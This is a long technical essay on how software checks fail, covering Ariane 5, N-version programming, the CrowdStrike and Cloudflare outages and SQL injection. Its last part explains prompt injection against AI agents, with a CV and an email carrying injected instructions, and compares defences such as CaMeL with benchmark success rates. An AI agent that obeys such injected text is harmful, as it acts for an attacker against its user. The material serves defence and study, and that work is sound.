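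The proposed precondition also contains mistakes, even though the two experts who wrote it knew what had gone wrong. It applies to a routine that receives a whole number, but the program failed while converting a floating-point number to a whole number, so the error would have occurred before the precondition was tested. It also sets no lower limit, although a large negative number would have caused the same failure.

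Garlington doubts that testing with contracts would have helped either, because Ariane 4's flight data would have satisfied the precondition. With Ariane 5's data, both units would have shut down, and engineers would have noticed that without a contract. He adds that switching contracts off after testing changes the program's timing and compiled code, so the program that flies differs slightly from the one tested. If the contract stays on during the flight, somebody still has to decide what the program should do when it is violated. Ariane 5's program detected the error but failed because of how it reacted.

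Jézéquel replied on a web page that the article was much less ambitious than Garlington assumed. Peter Ladkin, who compared the two positions in a paper for the University of Bielefeld (1998), called the accident a requirements error and found Garlington's criticism broadly correct. But he also thought programmers should always document the range of values they assume, and that the programming language should force them to.

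Ladkin's position seems the most reasonable. The word "probably" in Jézéquel and Meyer's claim is hard to defend because, without the flight path, engineers would have missed the problem with a contract as easily as they did in the reviews. However, the board wrote that a declaration of the unit's limits, which the specification lacked, would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's flight path. A contract would have been a simple way to put that declaration where later engineers could find it. This would have made the second step of the method, finding the assumptions, much easier, though it would not have removed the assumption.

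### A backup written by other programmers

The backup unit failed because it ran the same program. One possible remedy is *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write several programs to the same specification. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. The method works best if the programs contain different errors.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published in 1986. Without consulting one another, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared their answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

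The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst gave correct results in 99% of the tests. But they often failed together. Given their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times if the failures had been independent. This happened 1,255 times. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the mistakes were plausible misunderstandings of mathematics. The programs had to recognise when three points lie on a straight line. When they do, the angle between two of the points, seen from the third, is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. Students at both universities made the same mistakes, so a shared teacher doesn't explain them.

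Readers sometimes conclude from this experiment that extra versions are useless, but the published counts show otherwise. They make it possible to calculate how often an average pair or trio of these programs would have failed:

| Arrangement | Failures per million tests | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 702 | 702 |
| Two programs that both fail | 13 | 0.4 |
| Three programs of which at least two fail | 37 | 1.1 |

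A majority vote among three programs would have failed about 19 times less often than a single program, but an engineer who assumed independence would have expected it to fail over 600 times less often. Knight and Leveson wrote that their result doesn't mean the method never works, only that it may be less reliable than the theory predicts. They also warned that the result may not apply to other programs. The programs they tested had at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the students who wrote them had little professional experience.

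Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification caused the shared mistakes in their experiment, and earlier researchers had already tried it out and corrected it. On Ariane 5, the specification was at fault. A second team would have received the same instructions to shut down after any exception and to continue the alignment in flight, and it wouldn't have been given the flight path either. That team might still have protected all seven variables or stored the horizontal bias in a larger format, and its unit would then have kept working, but only by luck. Switching off the alignment function would have prevented the failure in both units.

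Using different programs for the same task is easier where the system can stop safely, which a rocket in flight cannot do. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their outputs differed.

Cost was a major obstacle to writing several versions of a program. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people are trying the method again. But versions written by the same model have a common source of mistakes, so engineers should measure how often the versions fail together before relying on a vote.

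### Faulty error handling in distributed systems

One accident can't show how often error handling does harm. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 198 randomly selected serious failures that users had reported in five programs for storing or processing data, most of which spread the work across many computers: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, MapReduce and Redis. Forty-eight of the failures were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost access or data.

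In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software signalled an error that need not have been serious and then handled it wrongly. The same was true of only 25% of the other failures. In all but one case, the programmers had written code to detect the error, but the code that handled it was wrong.

In 35% of the catastrophic failures, the mistake in the error handler was so simple that someone reading the code could have spotted it without knowing the system. Most of these handlers either did nothing or only logged the error. For example, HBase deleted the entry for a large table before splitting the table in two. When the split failed, the handler only logged the failure, and the data was lost. One handler in MapReduce contained little more than the comment "TODO", and its failure brought down a cluster of 4,000 computers.

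Other handlers reacted too strongly. In HDFS, each storage computer registers with a central one. The programmers wanted a storage computer to shut down if it had the wrong software version, but their handler shut it down after any error. A brief fault in the central computer then shut down all the storage computers. Ariane 5's navigation units failed in much the same way, because their specification required one drastic reaction to every kind of exception.

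Another 23% of the catastrophic failures came from handlers that took some knowledge of the system to judge, but any test that triggered the error once would have exposed the fault. In total, simple tests or reviews of the error-handling code could have caught 58% of the catastrophic failures. Yuan and colleagues also wrote a static analysis tool that looks for the simplest patterns, and they estimate that it could have prevented over 30% of these failures. In nine systems whose developers already used other bug-finding tools, it reported 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices. The developers had fixed or confirmed 143 of these.

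The study includes only errors that led to a reported failure, so it doesn't show that 92% of error handlers are faulty, or that programs would be safer without them. Errors that a handler dealt with correctly are missing from the sample, as Yuan and colleagues point out, and there may have been a great many of these. A high share is also partly what we should expect, because systems built to survive the failure of individual computers tend to collapse only when their recovery code fails. The sample of catastrophic failures is small too, and 21 of the 48 came from HBase.

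The study does show that writing an exception handler takes more than catching the error. The handler should react only to errors its author has thought about, and a test should trigger it at least once before the program goes into use. If nobody knows what the program should do after an error, adding a handler only postpones the decision. If the program doesn't need an operation, deleting it is simpler than working out how to recover when it fails.

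## The CrowdStrike and Cloudflare outages: validation that let bad files through

Companies can check data before a program uses it, instead of handling errors afterwards. CrowdStrike, which sells security software to businesses, runs a validator on the update files it sends to customers' computers. On 19 July 2024, one of these files passed the validator and then crashed the Windows computers that received it. Microsoft estimated at the time that the update had affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers.

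### The twenty-first field

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, watches a computer for signs of an attack. Part of it is a *driver* that runs inside the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. If an ordinary program tries to read memory that doesn't exist, Windows can stop that program and carry on, but if kernel code does the same, the whole computer crashes.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how a file of plain data could cause the outage. Attackers change their methods faster than the company can release new versions of Falcon, so it sends out separate files of patterns to look for. An interpreter in Falcon's driver compares these patterns with activity on the computer. Each pattern follows a template with numbered fields and gives each field either a condition or a *wildcard*, which matches anything.

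In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a template for spotting attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. The file that defines the templates listed 21 fields for it, but the code that passes data to the interpreter supplied only 20, so the assumption that the two numbers matched was false from the start. The mismatch did no harm for five months because every pattern had a wildcard in the last field and the interpreter never had to read it.

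One of the new patterns sent out on 19 July had a real condition in field 21. In simplified form, the interpreter then did this:

```
input = inputs[20]
if input == null: return nothing
read(input)
```

Positions start at 0, so `inputs[20]` is the 21st entry of a list that has only 20. CrowdStrike wrote the interpreter in C++, which let it read past the end of the list, as with the `ratings` array in the section on memory errors. The interpreter read whatever number came next in memory and treated it as an address. The runtime check on the second line only tests whether the address is empty. The address was wrong but not empty, so the third line tried to read memory that didn't exist. According to the Windows error message, an exception handler can't catch this kind of fault.

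### Why the validator and the tests missed it

The validator compared each pattern with the definitions file, which listed 21 fields, so it accepted a pattern with a condition in field 21. The engineers who wrote the pattern had no reason to suspect a problem, because their tool took its list of fields from the same file.

The tests had a different gap. CrowdStrike's automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all with a wildcard in field 21. A separate stress test used a pattern designed to match any value. The first few real pattern files also had wildcards in that field and worked, which must have made the template look reliable. But the tests and these early files provided evidence only about the first 20 fields.

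Microsoft's certification programme couldn't catch the fault either. It tests each new version of the driver with the pattern files that exist at the time. CrowdStrike can send new files afterwards because it classifies them as configuration data rather than code, but a change in data can make a program run a line of code it has never run before.

A much simpler test would probably have caught the problem without anyone needing to know how many fields there were. If someone had loaded the new file on a single Windows computer with Falcon installed, the computer would have crashed the next time Windows reported the relevant kind of event.

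### CrowdStrike's repairs

CrowdStrike made or announced many changes within a month. Most of them are checks.

| Repair | Kind | What the design still relies on |
|---|---|---|
| The interpreter tests whether a field exists before reading it | Runtime check | Skipping the missing field is harmless |
| The validator rejects patterns that use more fields than the code supplies | Corrected validation | The validator has the right number |
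| Tests use a real condition in every field | Testing | Real patterns resemble the tested ones |
| The build tool compares the two field counts | Check before release | The tool examines every template |
| New patterns go to a few computers first | Staged release | Faults show up quickly on those computers |
| Security functions run outside the kernel | Removal | Windows offers the functions a security product needs |

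CrowdStrike developed the build tool's comparison on the day of the outage and put it into use eight days later. The comparison resembles King's use of types because a mismatch now prevents CrowdStrike from building the new version, so the error is caught before it reaches anyone's computer. The company also corrected the code to supply all 21 fields. But the tool still has to compare two counts. If it generated the code and the definitions from one list, there would be only one count and no need for the comparison.

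The last repair removes a different assumption, that the driver never makes a forbidden memory access. If Falcon ran as an ordinary program, the same mistake would stop Falcon but leave the computer running, though without protection. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that the outage started a debate about whether Microsoft should let other companies run software in the kernel at all. CrowdStrike argues that a kernel driver can see new processes as they start, block a harmful file before it reaches the disk, and load early enough to catch malware that starts before ordinary programs. In August 2024 it wrote that Windows still needed significant work before a good security product could do without a kernel driver. In June 2025 Microsoft announced that it would let selected security companies test new Windows features for running their products outside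 the kernel.

### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that stands between many websites and their visitors. Every request passes through a program called the core proxy, which applies the website owner's security settings. One part of the proxy uses a machine learning model to score how likely a request is to come from a bot. Cloudflare lists the model's inputs, or *features*, in a file that it rebuilds every five minutes and sends to all its machines.

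Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions that was meant to improve security and reliability. The program that builds the file asked the database for a list of columns:

`SELECT name, type FROM system.columns WHERE table = 'http_requests_features'`

This query specifies a table but not the database it belongs to. Before the change, the program's account could see only one database when listing columns, so the query had always returned the right ones. After the change, the account could also see a second database, which held the underlying tables, so the query returned their columns too. Filtering by database name would have removed the assumption that only one database is visible.

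The duplicates took the file past a limit of 200 features. The model was using about 60, so the limit must have seemed generous. It existed because the proxy reserves memory for the features in advance to save time. The new version of the proxy, written in Rust, noticed that the file was too long, and this check worked correctly. But the code that received the error looked roughly like this:

`let features = load_features(file).unwrap();`

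A Rust function that can fail returns either a value or an error. Calling `unwrap` on the result gives the value or, if there is an error, makes the program panic. The proxy panicked, and visitors to Cloudflare customers' websites saw error pages.

Some customers were still on the older proxy, which kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who didn't use the scores noticed nothing, so for them continuing with a wrong number was clearly better than stopping, as it would have been on Ariane 5. Customers who had told Cloudflare to block bots had another kind of outage, in which they turned away many genuine visitors with no error message.

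Engineers were updating the database one part at a time, so at first the query produced a good file or a bad one depending on where it ran. The network failed, recovered and failed again, which made Cloudflare's staff suspect an attack. By coincidence, the company's status page, which ran on another company's equipment, also went down. Most traffic was back to normal by 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the first errors. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019.

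### Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025

Seventeen days later, Cloudflare's engineers were protecting customers against a serious vulnerability in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The firewall needed to hold more of each request in memory for inspection, so they raised the limit from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte. While releasing this change gradually, they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so they switched it off using a system that changes every server within seconds.

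As Cloudflare (2025) explains, the tool relied on a rule whose action was "execute", which tells the proxy to evaluate another set of rules. The engineers disabled it with a *kill switch*, a mechanism for turning off a misbehaving rule quickly. They followed the standard procedure, and the kill switch had helped in several earlier incidents, but nobody had ever used it on an "execute" rule. The older proxy skipped the rule, as intended, and then reached this code in the language Lua, slightly simplified here:

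```
if rule.action == "execute" then
    rule.execute.results = results[rule.execute.index]
end
```

The proxy normally creates `rule.execute` when it executes the rule. This time it skipped the rule, so `rule.execute` didn't exist and the second line failed. The mistake had been in the code for many years. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers responsible for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

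The Surfing Complexity blog post *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still defends kill switches. Every system eventually does something its designers didn't expect, and it's then useful to be able to change its behaviour without installing new software. That seems right, but kill switch code seldom runs, so an unusual case can stay untested for years.

### What Rust's types prevented

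Cloudflare wrote that languages with strong type systems prevent this kind of mistake, and that the Rust code in its new proxy didn't contain it. In Rust, a value that may be missing has the type `Option`, and the programmer can't use it without dealing with both cases:

```
match rule.execute {
    Some(details) => add_results(details),
    None => {}
}
```

If the programmer leaves out the line for `None`, the compiler rejects the program. Lua has no such check, so the programmer has to remember that the value can be missing.

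Cloudflare's statement is accurate about its own replacement code, but a careless translation of the Lua line could have used `rule.execute.unwrap()`, which compiles but panics when the value is missing. The compiler forces the programmer to acknowledge that something can be absent or fail, but the programmer decides what happens then. In November, a programmer had used `unwrap` on a possible error, probably because a file with more than 200 features seemed impossible.

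Rust would also have helped CrowdStrike only partly. Its bounds check would have stopped the interpreter from reading a meaningless address, but a panic inside the kernel may still crash the computer.

Cloudflare (2026) has since banned `unwrap` outside tests and build scripts, and AI systems review new code for violations. The company says its new rules would have stopped both faults before release. This is plausible for the November fault, since `unwrap` is easy to find automatically. The Lua fault falls under a far more general rule, that a service must validate the state of whatever it depends on. To catch it, a reviewer would have had to consider what happens when an "execute" rule is skipped, and nobody had thought of that case in years. Banning `unwrap` also doesn't guarantee that code will handle the error sensibly, and Yuan and colleagues found plenty of error handlers that did nothing.

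### Checks that share the mistake

Three of the checks in these outages worked as intended, but each tested a slightly different condition from the one the next step depended on.

| Check | What it tested | What the next step needed |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's validator | The pattern uses only defined fields | The code supplies those fields |
| The interpreter's test for an empty address | The address is not empty | The address is valid |
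| The `if` in Cloudflare's Lua code | The rule's action is "execute" | The proxy has executed the rule |

In each row, the author believed that the first statement implied the second. A validator based on the same assumption as the code it checks can't catch an error in that assumption. CrowdStrike could have made its validator stricter in other ways, but the validator would still have approved the pattern as long as it took the number 21 from the definitions file. In the formula *q*(1 − *c*) + *a*, the share *c* of bad cases that the check catches is therefore zero for this fault, even if it is high for others.

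Before its November outage, Cloudflare was suspicious of files from customers but trusted the ones it generated itself. It afterwards promised to handle both in the same way. Khlebnikov and Lakos would put a customer's file outside the program's boundary, where validation has to stay on. Cloudflare's own file seemed to come from inside the boundary, but it depended on a database that another team could change.

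A validator can avoid the problem if it gets its facts from another source. CrowdStrike's corrected validator compares the pattern with what the code supplies rather than what the definitions specify. Running the real interpreter on the new file is a better test because it doesn't rely on a description of the interpreter. Having a different person write the check also helps, but less than one might hope, because people working independently can make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's students did.

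### Self-checks added by other programmers

Leveson, Cha and colleagues (1990), in *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection*, measured how much such outside checks catch. They took eight of the 27 missile programs from Knight and Leveson's experiment and hired 24 computer science graduate students for a week. Three students worked separately on each program. Each student studied the specification, read the code, and then added *self-checks*, runtime checks that report when the program's results look wrong. They could add as many as they liked, anywhere in the program.

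The self-checks found as many faults as comparing the outputs of different versions did, but not the same ones. The students' checks also varied widely in quality, and some reported errors that didn't exist.

Five years later, *An Empirical Study on Software Error Detection*, by So, Lim and colleagues, re-examined four of the eight programs. Three teams of two people inspected the code in structured meetings, a method known as *Fagan inspection*. The earlier experiments had revealed 16 faults in these programs, and the inspections uncovered one more. Of these 17 faults, the self-check experiment and comparing versions had each found 11, and the inspections found 14. Each figure counts a fault if at least one student, comparison or team found it. On average, a single team found fewer than half of the known faults.

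The students in the self-check experiment found 7 of their 11 faults while reading the code, before running any checks. Much of the benefit therefore came from a second person trying to understand the program, which an ordinary review also provides. In a study by So and colleagues, inspection took fewer hours per fault found than writing self-checks, though they warned against relying on one small experiment.

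The extra fault shows how a good check can still miss something. The program treated two horizontal coordinates as equal if they were very close, then used the wrong one to calculate a slope, an error that matters only in rare cases. One of the three students who worked on this program overlooked the mistake but added a self-check that would have caught it. None of more than a million random test inputs triggered the check.

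These programs rarely failed to begin with, so their remaining faults were hard to find, and the results probably understate what self-checks can do for ordinary software. Even so, the results make it doubtful that any one method of checking will find nearly every fault.

### Sending a change to a few machines first

The strongest case for checks in these outages is *staged release*, which means sending a change to a small group of machines, watching them, and sending it to more only if nothing goes wrong. Otherwise, the company *rolls back* to the previous version. Staged release can catch a fault without anyone knowing which assumption is false. CrowdStrike's engineers would not have had to think of the 21st field, because the first group of computers would have crashed. If that group had been one in a thousand of the 8.5 million machines, about 8,500 would have crashed instead of all of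 them.

Both companies already took more care with software than with data. Cloudflare releases new software first to its own employees, then to non-paying customers, and then to everyone else, and rolls it back automatically if a measurement looks wrong. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the plan it published after the second outage, says that configuration changes skipped these steps and reached 90% of its servers within seconds. On 5 December, Cloudflare's engineers released the larger limit gradually, which exposed a minor problem. They responded with an instant change, which caused the outage.

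The updates went out quickly because bots and attackers constantly change their behaviour, and a late update leaves customers exposed in the meantime. But Cloudflare concluded that it rarely needs to change everything within seconds. In May 2026 it announced that most internal configuration changes now go out in stages, through a new system that monitors for problems and automatically reverses bad changes. CrowdStrike likewise sends new patterns to successively larger groups and lets customers choose when to receive them.

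Cloudflare has also changed what a program does with a bad file. The program should keep using the last good one. If there isn't one, the engineers decide for each service whether to *fail open* (let traffic through with less protection) or *fail closed* (block it). Failing open makes sense for bot scores, since most website owners would rather admit some bots than lose every visitor. Failing open would be dangerous for Cloudflare Access, which controls who may log in to companies' internal systems. During the November outage, Access turned most users away, but nobody got in without authentication.

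Staged release misses faults that appear slowly or only on unusual machines. It also needs a measurement that reveals the problem, and the older proxy gave scores of zero without producing any errors to count. Rollback works only while the machines can still receive the correction. A Windows computer that crashes during start-up can't download anything, and it took ten days to bring about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors back online. Cloudflare's staff had trouble reaching their own tools in both of the company's outages because its security systems kept them out. In November, many customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page used a Cloudflare product that was down. Cloudflare has since set up backup access to 18 important services, and in April 2026 more than 200 of its staff practised the emergency procedures.

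On 20 February 2026, a faulty change made as part of the same safety programme caused another outage at Cloudflare. The change was an attempt to automate a risky task that staff had been doing by hand, removing customers' address ranges from the network.

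## Untrusted text: SQL injection and prompt injection

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare caused their outages with files they made themselves. Most programs also take in text from strangers, and a stranger can write text that the program treats as a command. Security engineers call this *injection*. Databases have had a reliable remedy for more than twenty years. Language models have a similar problem, but nobody has found an equally reliable remedy inside the model.

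### A customer's name inside a command

Suppose a bank's program looks up a balance by inserting a customer's name into an SQL command:

`query = "SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = '" + name + "'"`

For the name `alice`, the database returns one balance. Somebody who types `x' OR '1'='1` turns the query into a different command:

`SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = 'x' OR '1'='1'`

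The quotation mark after `x` ends the name early, so the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the condition is true for every row, and the database returns everyone's balance. The program is safe only on the assumption that no name contains SQL.

The bank could filter the input, but rejecting names with a quotation mark would turn away a customer called O'Brien. It could also use a blocklist of suspicious words such as OR, but an attacker will look for a command that avoids them. *Escaping* is more precise. The program doubles each quotation mark, so the database reads `O''Brien` as a name with one quotation mark in it. This works for the query above, but escaping rules differ between databases, and doubling does nothing for an account number that appears in the command without quotation marks. A programmer who forgets to escape one input also leaves a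 vulnerability. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, strongly discourages escaping because it isn't guaranteed to stop every injection.

A *parameterised query* gives the database the command and the data separately:

`run("SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = ?", name)`

The question mark is a placeholder for a value. The database interprets the command without the name, so nothing in the name can change what the command does. If somebody types `x' OR '1'='1`, the database looks for a customer with exactly that name and finds none. Names that contain an apostrophe also work, so O'Brien can see his balance again.

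The redesign removes the assumption, because the query is now safe whatever SQL a name contains. It is also easier to write than a good filter. The remaining assumptions are that the database and its software library keep command and data apart, and that programmers write every query this way.

Some parts of a command, such as table names, column names and the sort direction, can't be parameters. OWASP recommends taking these from the program's own code. If a customer chooses a sort order, the program can convert the choice to true or false and then add `ASC` or `DESC` itself, which amounts to an allowlist with two entries and keeps anything the customer typed out of the command.

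A parameterised query also doesn't check whether the customer is allowed to see the balance. Anyone who enters Alice's name will see her balance unless other code checks that the name belongs to the person logged in. OWASP recommends limiting what each part of a website can do in the database, so that a login page, for example, can read the table of users but not change it. Such limits are a good second layer because they don't depend on recognising an attack, so they still apply to an input that slips past a filter.

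### The same report every year

Attackers can also insert commands into web pages by submitting them as text, which is called *cross-site scripting*. If a shop's website displays customers' reviews, somebody can submit a review that contains program code, and the browser of anyone who opens the page may run it.

The standard remedy is *output encoding*, in which the program replaces special characters just before it puts the text on the page. For example, `<` becomes `&lt;`, which a browser displays as `<` but doesn't treat as the start of an HTML tag. The correct encoding depends on where the text goes, because a paragraph, a link and a script follow different rules.

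In a LessWrong post also titled *Security Mindset*, elspood (2022), who has worked in computer security since 2000, describes a client who never applied this remedy. elspood tested the organisation's security once a year and each time reported the same cross-site scripting vulnerability in the same form. Each time, the client's programmers extended a filter to block the latest example. The filter grew more complicated every year, and elspood got past it again in the next test.

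elspood calls such blocklists useless but recommends making them anyway. The software industry needed many examples of cross-site scripting, and many failed filters, before people understood what a correct fix looked like. One more example may be what makes a programmer stop inspecting the input and start encoding the output. The client had plenty of examples, however, and the correct fix was already known.

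Output encoding is a kind of escaping, which OWASP discourages for SQL. Web pages use it because a page usually reaches the browser as a single text that mixes commands and content, often with no equivalent of the question mark that holds a place for content in a SQL query. Encoding can work because browsers follow fixed rules about which characters start a command. Many web toolkits now encode text automatically, so programmers don't have to remember to do it.

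elspood later spent years looking for ways to make whole classes of vulnerabilities impossible for a developer to introduce, and found practical ones for only about 80% of web application vulnerabilities. This is one person's estimate, but it comes from somebody who wanted the approach to succeed.

### Why SQL injection persists

*Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024) is an alert to software companies from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and the FBI. It followed attacks on a file transfer program that affected thousands of organisations. According to the alert, MySQL introduced parameterised queries in 2004, and experts were calling SQL injection "unforgivable" by 2007.

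MITRE, a US nonprofit that maintains a catalogue of software weaknesses, nevertheless ranks SQL injection second in its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third the year before. Cross-site scripting is first. The ranking is based on how many published vulnerabilities each weakness causes and how severe they are, so it doesn't show what share of websites is vulnerable. Most sites may well be safe while many less carefully written products keep SQL injection near the top.

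Programmers can still write queries the old way, by joining pieces of text. This is one of the first things they learn, and the resulting query passes every test that uses ordinary names. The mistake becomes visible only when somebody attacks. CISA and the FBI therefore recommend development libraries that make the safe method the default, and checks on every proposed code change. Kern's safe abstractions at Google work in much the same way.

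Companies also have little reason to hurry if their customers bear most of the damage. In elspood's experience, the best predictor of an organisation's rate of security defects was how strongly its leaders supported security work. One company threatened to dismiss any developer who closed a security defect without fixing it.

CISA reached a similar conclusion in an August 2026 review. According to Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026), 41.5% of the entries in the agency's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities are of types that have appeared in MITRE's ranking nearly every year since 2019. CISA blames organisational culture rather than a lack of technical solutions. Help Net Security objects that the review doesn't explain why years of voluntary pledges by software companies have achieved so little.

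### One stream of text

A *language model* is an AI system that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. An *agent* uses a language model to choose actions, such as searching a mailbox or sending an email, and carries them out with tools. *Prompt injection* occurs when text that an agent was only supposed to process influences the agent as an instruction would.

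In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a recruitment program whose developer tells a model to score CVs. One applicant's CV contains an instruction to approve the applicant. The developer thinks of the scoring instruction as a command and the CV as data, but the model receives both as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next.

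Developers can put markers around the CV, and AI companies train models to give less weight to anything inside them. But the markers are tokens too, and the model has only learned to treat them differently. It has no separate mechanism that stops it from acting on the CV, like the one that stops a database from executing a parameter. Output encoding doesn't help either. It protects a browser by replacing the particular characters the browser reacts to, but a model can understand an instruction in almost any wording.

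David C therefore thinks the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous, because it suggests somebody will find the equivalent of a parameterised query. He thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable in current models. He prefers to compare the model to a *confused deputy*, a component that has more permissions than the attacker and uses them on the attacker's behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". Developers should therefore limit what the model can do with safeguards outside it, and if the remaining risk is too high, they may have to do the task without a model.

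### Training, detectors and confirmation

Most defences keep the agent's design and add something to it. AI companies train models to follow the user's instructions and ignore those in documents. Developers add detectors, often smaller language models, that look for injected instructions in incoming text. They also have the agent ask its user before it does anything important.

Training appears to help a great deal. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested agents based on five models, with no protection beyond the models' training. Injected instructions succeeded in 36.1% of the tests with GPT-4.1 and 24.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in only 1.5% with the newer Claude Fable 5 and in none of the 949 tests with GPT-5.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite also had a low rate, 2.1%, but this may be because it was bad at carrying out the attacker's tasks, as it failed most ordinary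 ones too.

The benchmark also used a fixed set of attacks, whereas real attackers change theirs until one works. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against taking the zero to mean immunity, because large-scale adaptive testing has found successful attacks against every leading model it covered.

Detectors have the same weakness. Researchers have defeated many published detectors through adaptive testing, in which they tailor their attacks to the specific defence. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) points out that a detector forces an attacker to deceive two models instead of one. But if both are language models, they may misunderstand the same text, which would be another correlated failure.

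Asking the user to approve an action is a different kind of safeguard. It works best when requests are rare and easy to judge, such as "Send the budget to bob@example.com?" A user who has to approve forty file operations will probably stop reading them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that checking a draft is much harder over a voice interface than on a screen, and that even an attentive user can miss a subtle manipulation.

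All of these layers are worth having if they add little overhead. But even with them, the agent's safety still depends on the assumption that no injected instruction gets past the training, the detector and the user.

### CaMeL and an email from Bob

CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, changes the design instead. It builds on programmer Simon Willison's proposal to use two models, one that acts and one that reads. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parts of CaMeL fit together.

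Suppose Alice tells her agent, "Send the budget file to the address Bob gives in his last email." Bob's email quotes a supplier's message, to which someone has added an instruction telling the agent to forward Alice's whole mailbox to a stranger.

**The plan.** The first model, the *planner*, sees Alice's request and a description of the available tools, but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the language Python, which in simplified notation looks like this:

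```
mail = last_email(sender="Bob")
address = reader("Which address does Bob give?", mail, EmailAddress)
file = get_file("budget.pdf")
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
```

An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program line by line. It fetches Bob's email and passes it to a second model, the *reader*, which has no tools and must return its answer in the format the program specifies, here an email address. Even if the reader follows the injected instruction, it can't forward anything. The planner never receives the email or the answer, and the program has no line that forwards the mailbox.

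The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. `address` comes from an email, so it is untrusted. `file` comes from Alice's storage, and only Alice and her colleagues may read it. When the program combines values, the result inherits their restrictions.

**The policy check.** The reader could still return the stranger's address instead of Bob's, and the last line would send the budget to the stranger. Before each action, the interpreter runs a *policy*, a small piece of code that checks the tool, the values and their labels, then allows or blocks the action. A policy might allow a private file to be sent only to people who have permission to read it. The stranger doesn't have permission, so the interpreter blocks the email.

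The first two steps remove the assumption that the email must be free of instructions for Alice's agent to choose the right actions. The agent now chooses them before it reads the email. This is as close as CaMeL gets to a parameterised query, since the program is the command and the email only supplies a value for it. The email can still confuse the model as easily as before, but it can't change which actions the agent has chosen.

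The last step is a runtime check outside the model. The design still relies on the reader returning the right address, and the policy catches some cases where it doesn't. The policy only compares the recipient with a list of people. It doesn't have to interpret the email or recognise an attack, as a detector does, so rewording the injected instruction doesn't help the attacker.

Alice wouldn't need this check if she named the recipient herself. If she says "Send the budget file to bob@example.com", the address comes from her request, and no email can change it.

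### Results and costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues built their tests from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated email, banking, chat and travel systems while some of the data contains injected instructions. They divided the work between several agents, each with its own tools. The attacks succeeded in an average of 12.9% of the tests across the five models without CaMeL, and in 0.2% when every agent used it.

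These tests ran with all policies switched off, so the improvement came from the fixed plan and the separate reader. This is good evidence for the part of CaMeL that removes an assumption. The tests didn't measure how well the policies work or how often they would block something the user wanted.

CaMeL couldn't improve the result for GPT-5.5, because the undefended agent had resisted every attack in the benchmark. The reason to use CaMeL with such a model is to protect against attacks the benchmark leaves out. An email can't make the agent forward the mailbox if the fixed plan has no step for it, but nobody can guarantee that a trained model would resist every persuasive email.

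CaMeL also makes agents less capable. It lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points on AssetOpsBench, in which one agent distributes industrial maintenance tasks to four specialised agents. The average loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models seem to be better at writing a complete plan in advance, so the loss may continue to shrink as models improve.

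Part of the difficulty is that the planner has to write code for data it will never see. An ordinary agent can look at a search result before deciding how to read it. With CaMeL, developers must first describe the exact form of each tool's results, though only once per tool.

The extra model calls add expense and delay. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which compares defences using GPT-4o, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent for the median AgentDojo task. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. On 17 tasks, input rose from about 1.8 million to 3 million tokens and output from about 13,000 to 456,000. The evaluation with defences allowed five attempts at each task, so this comparison probably exaggerates how many extra tokens CaMeL itself needs.

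### What CaMeL leaves open

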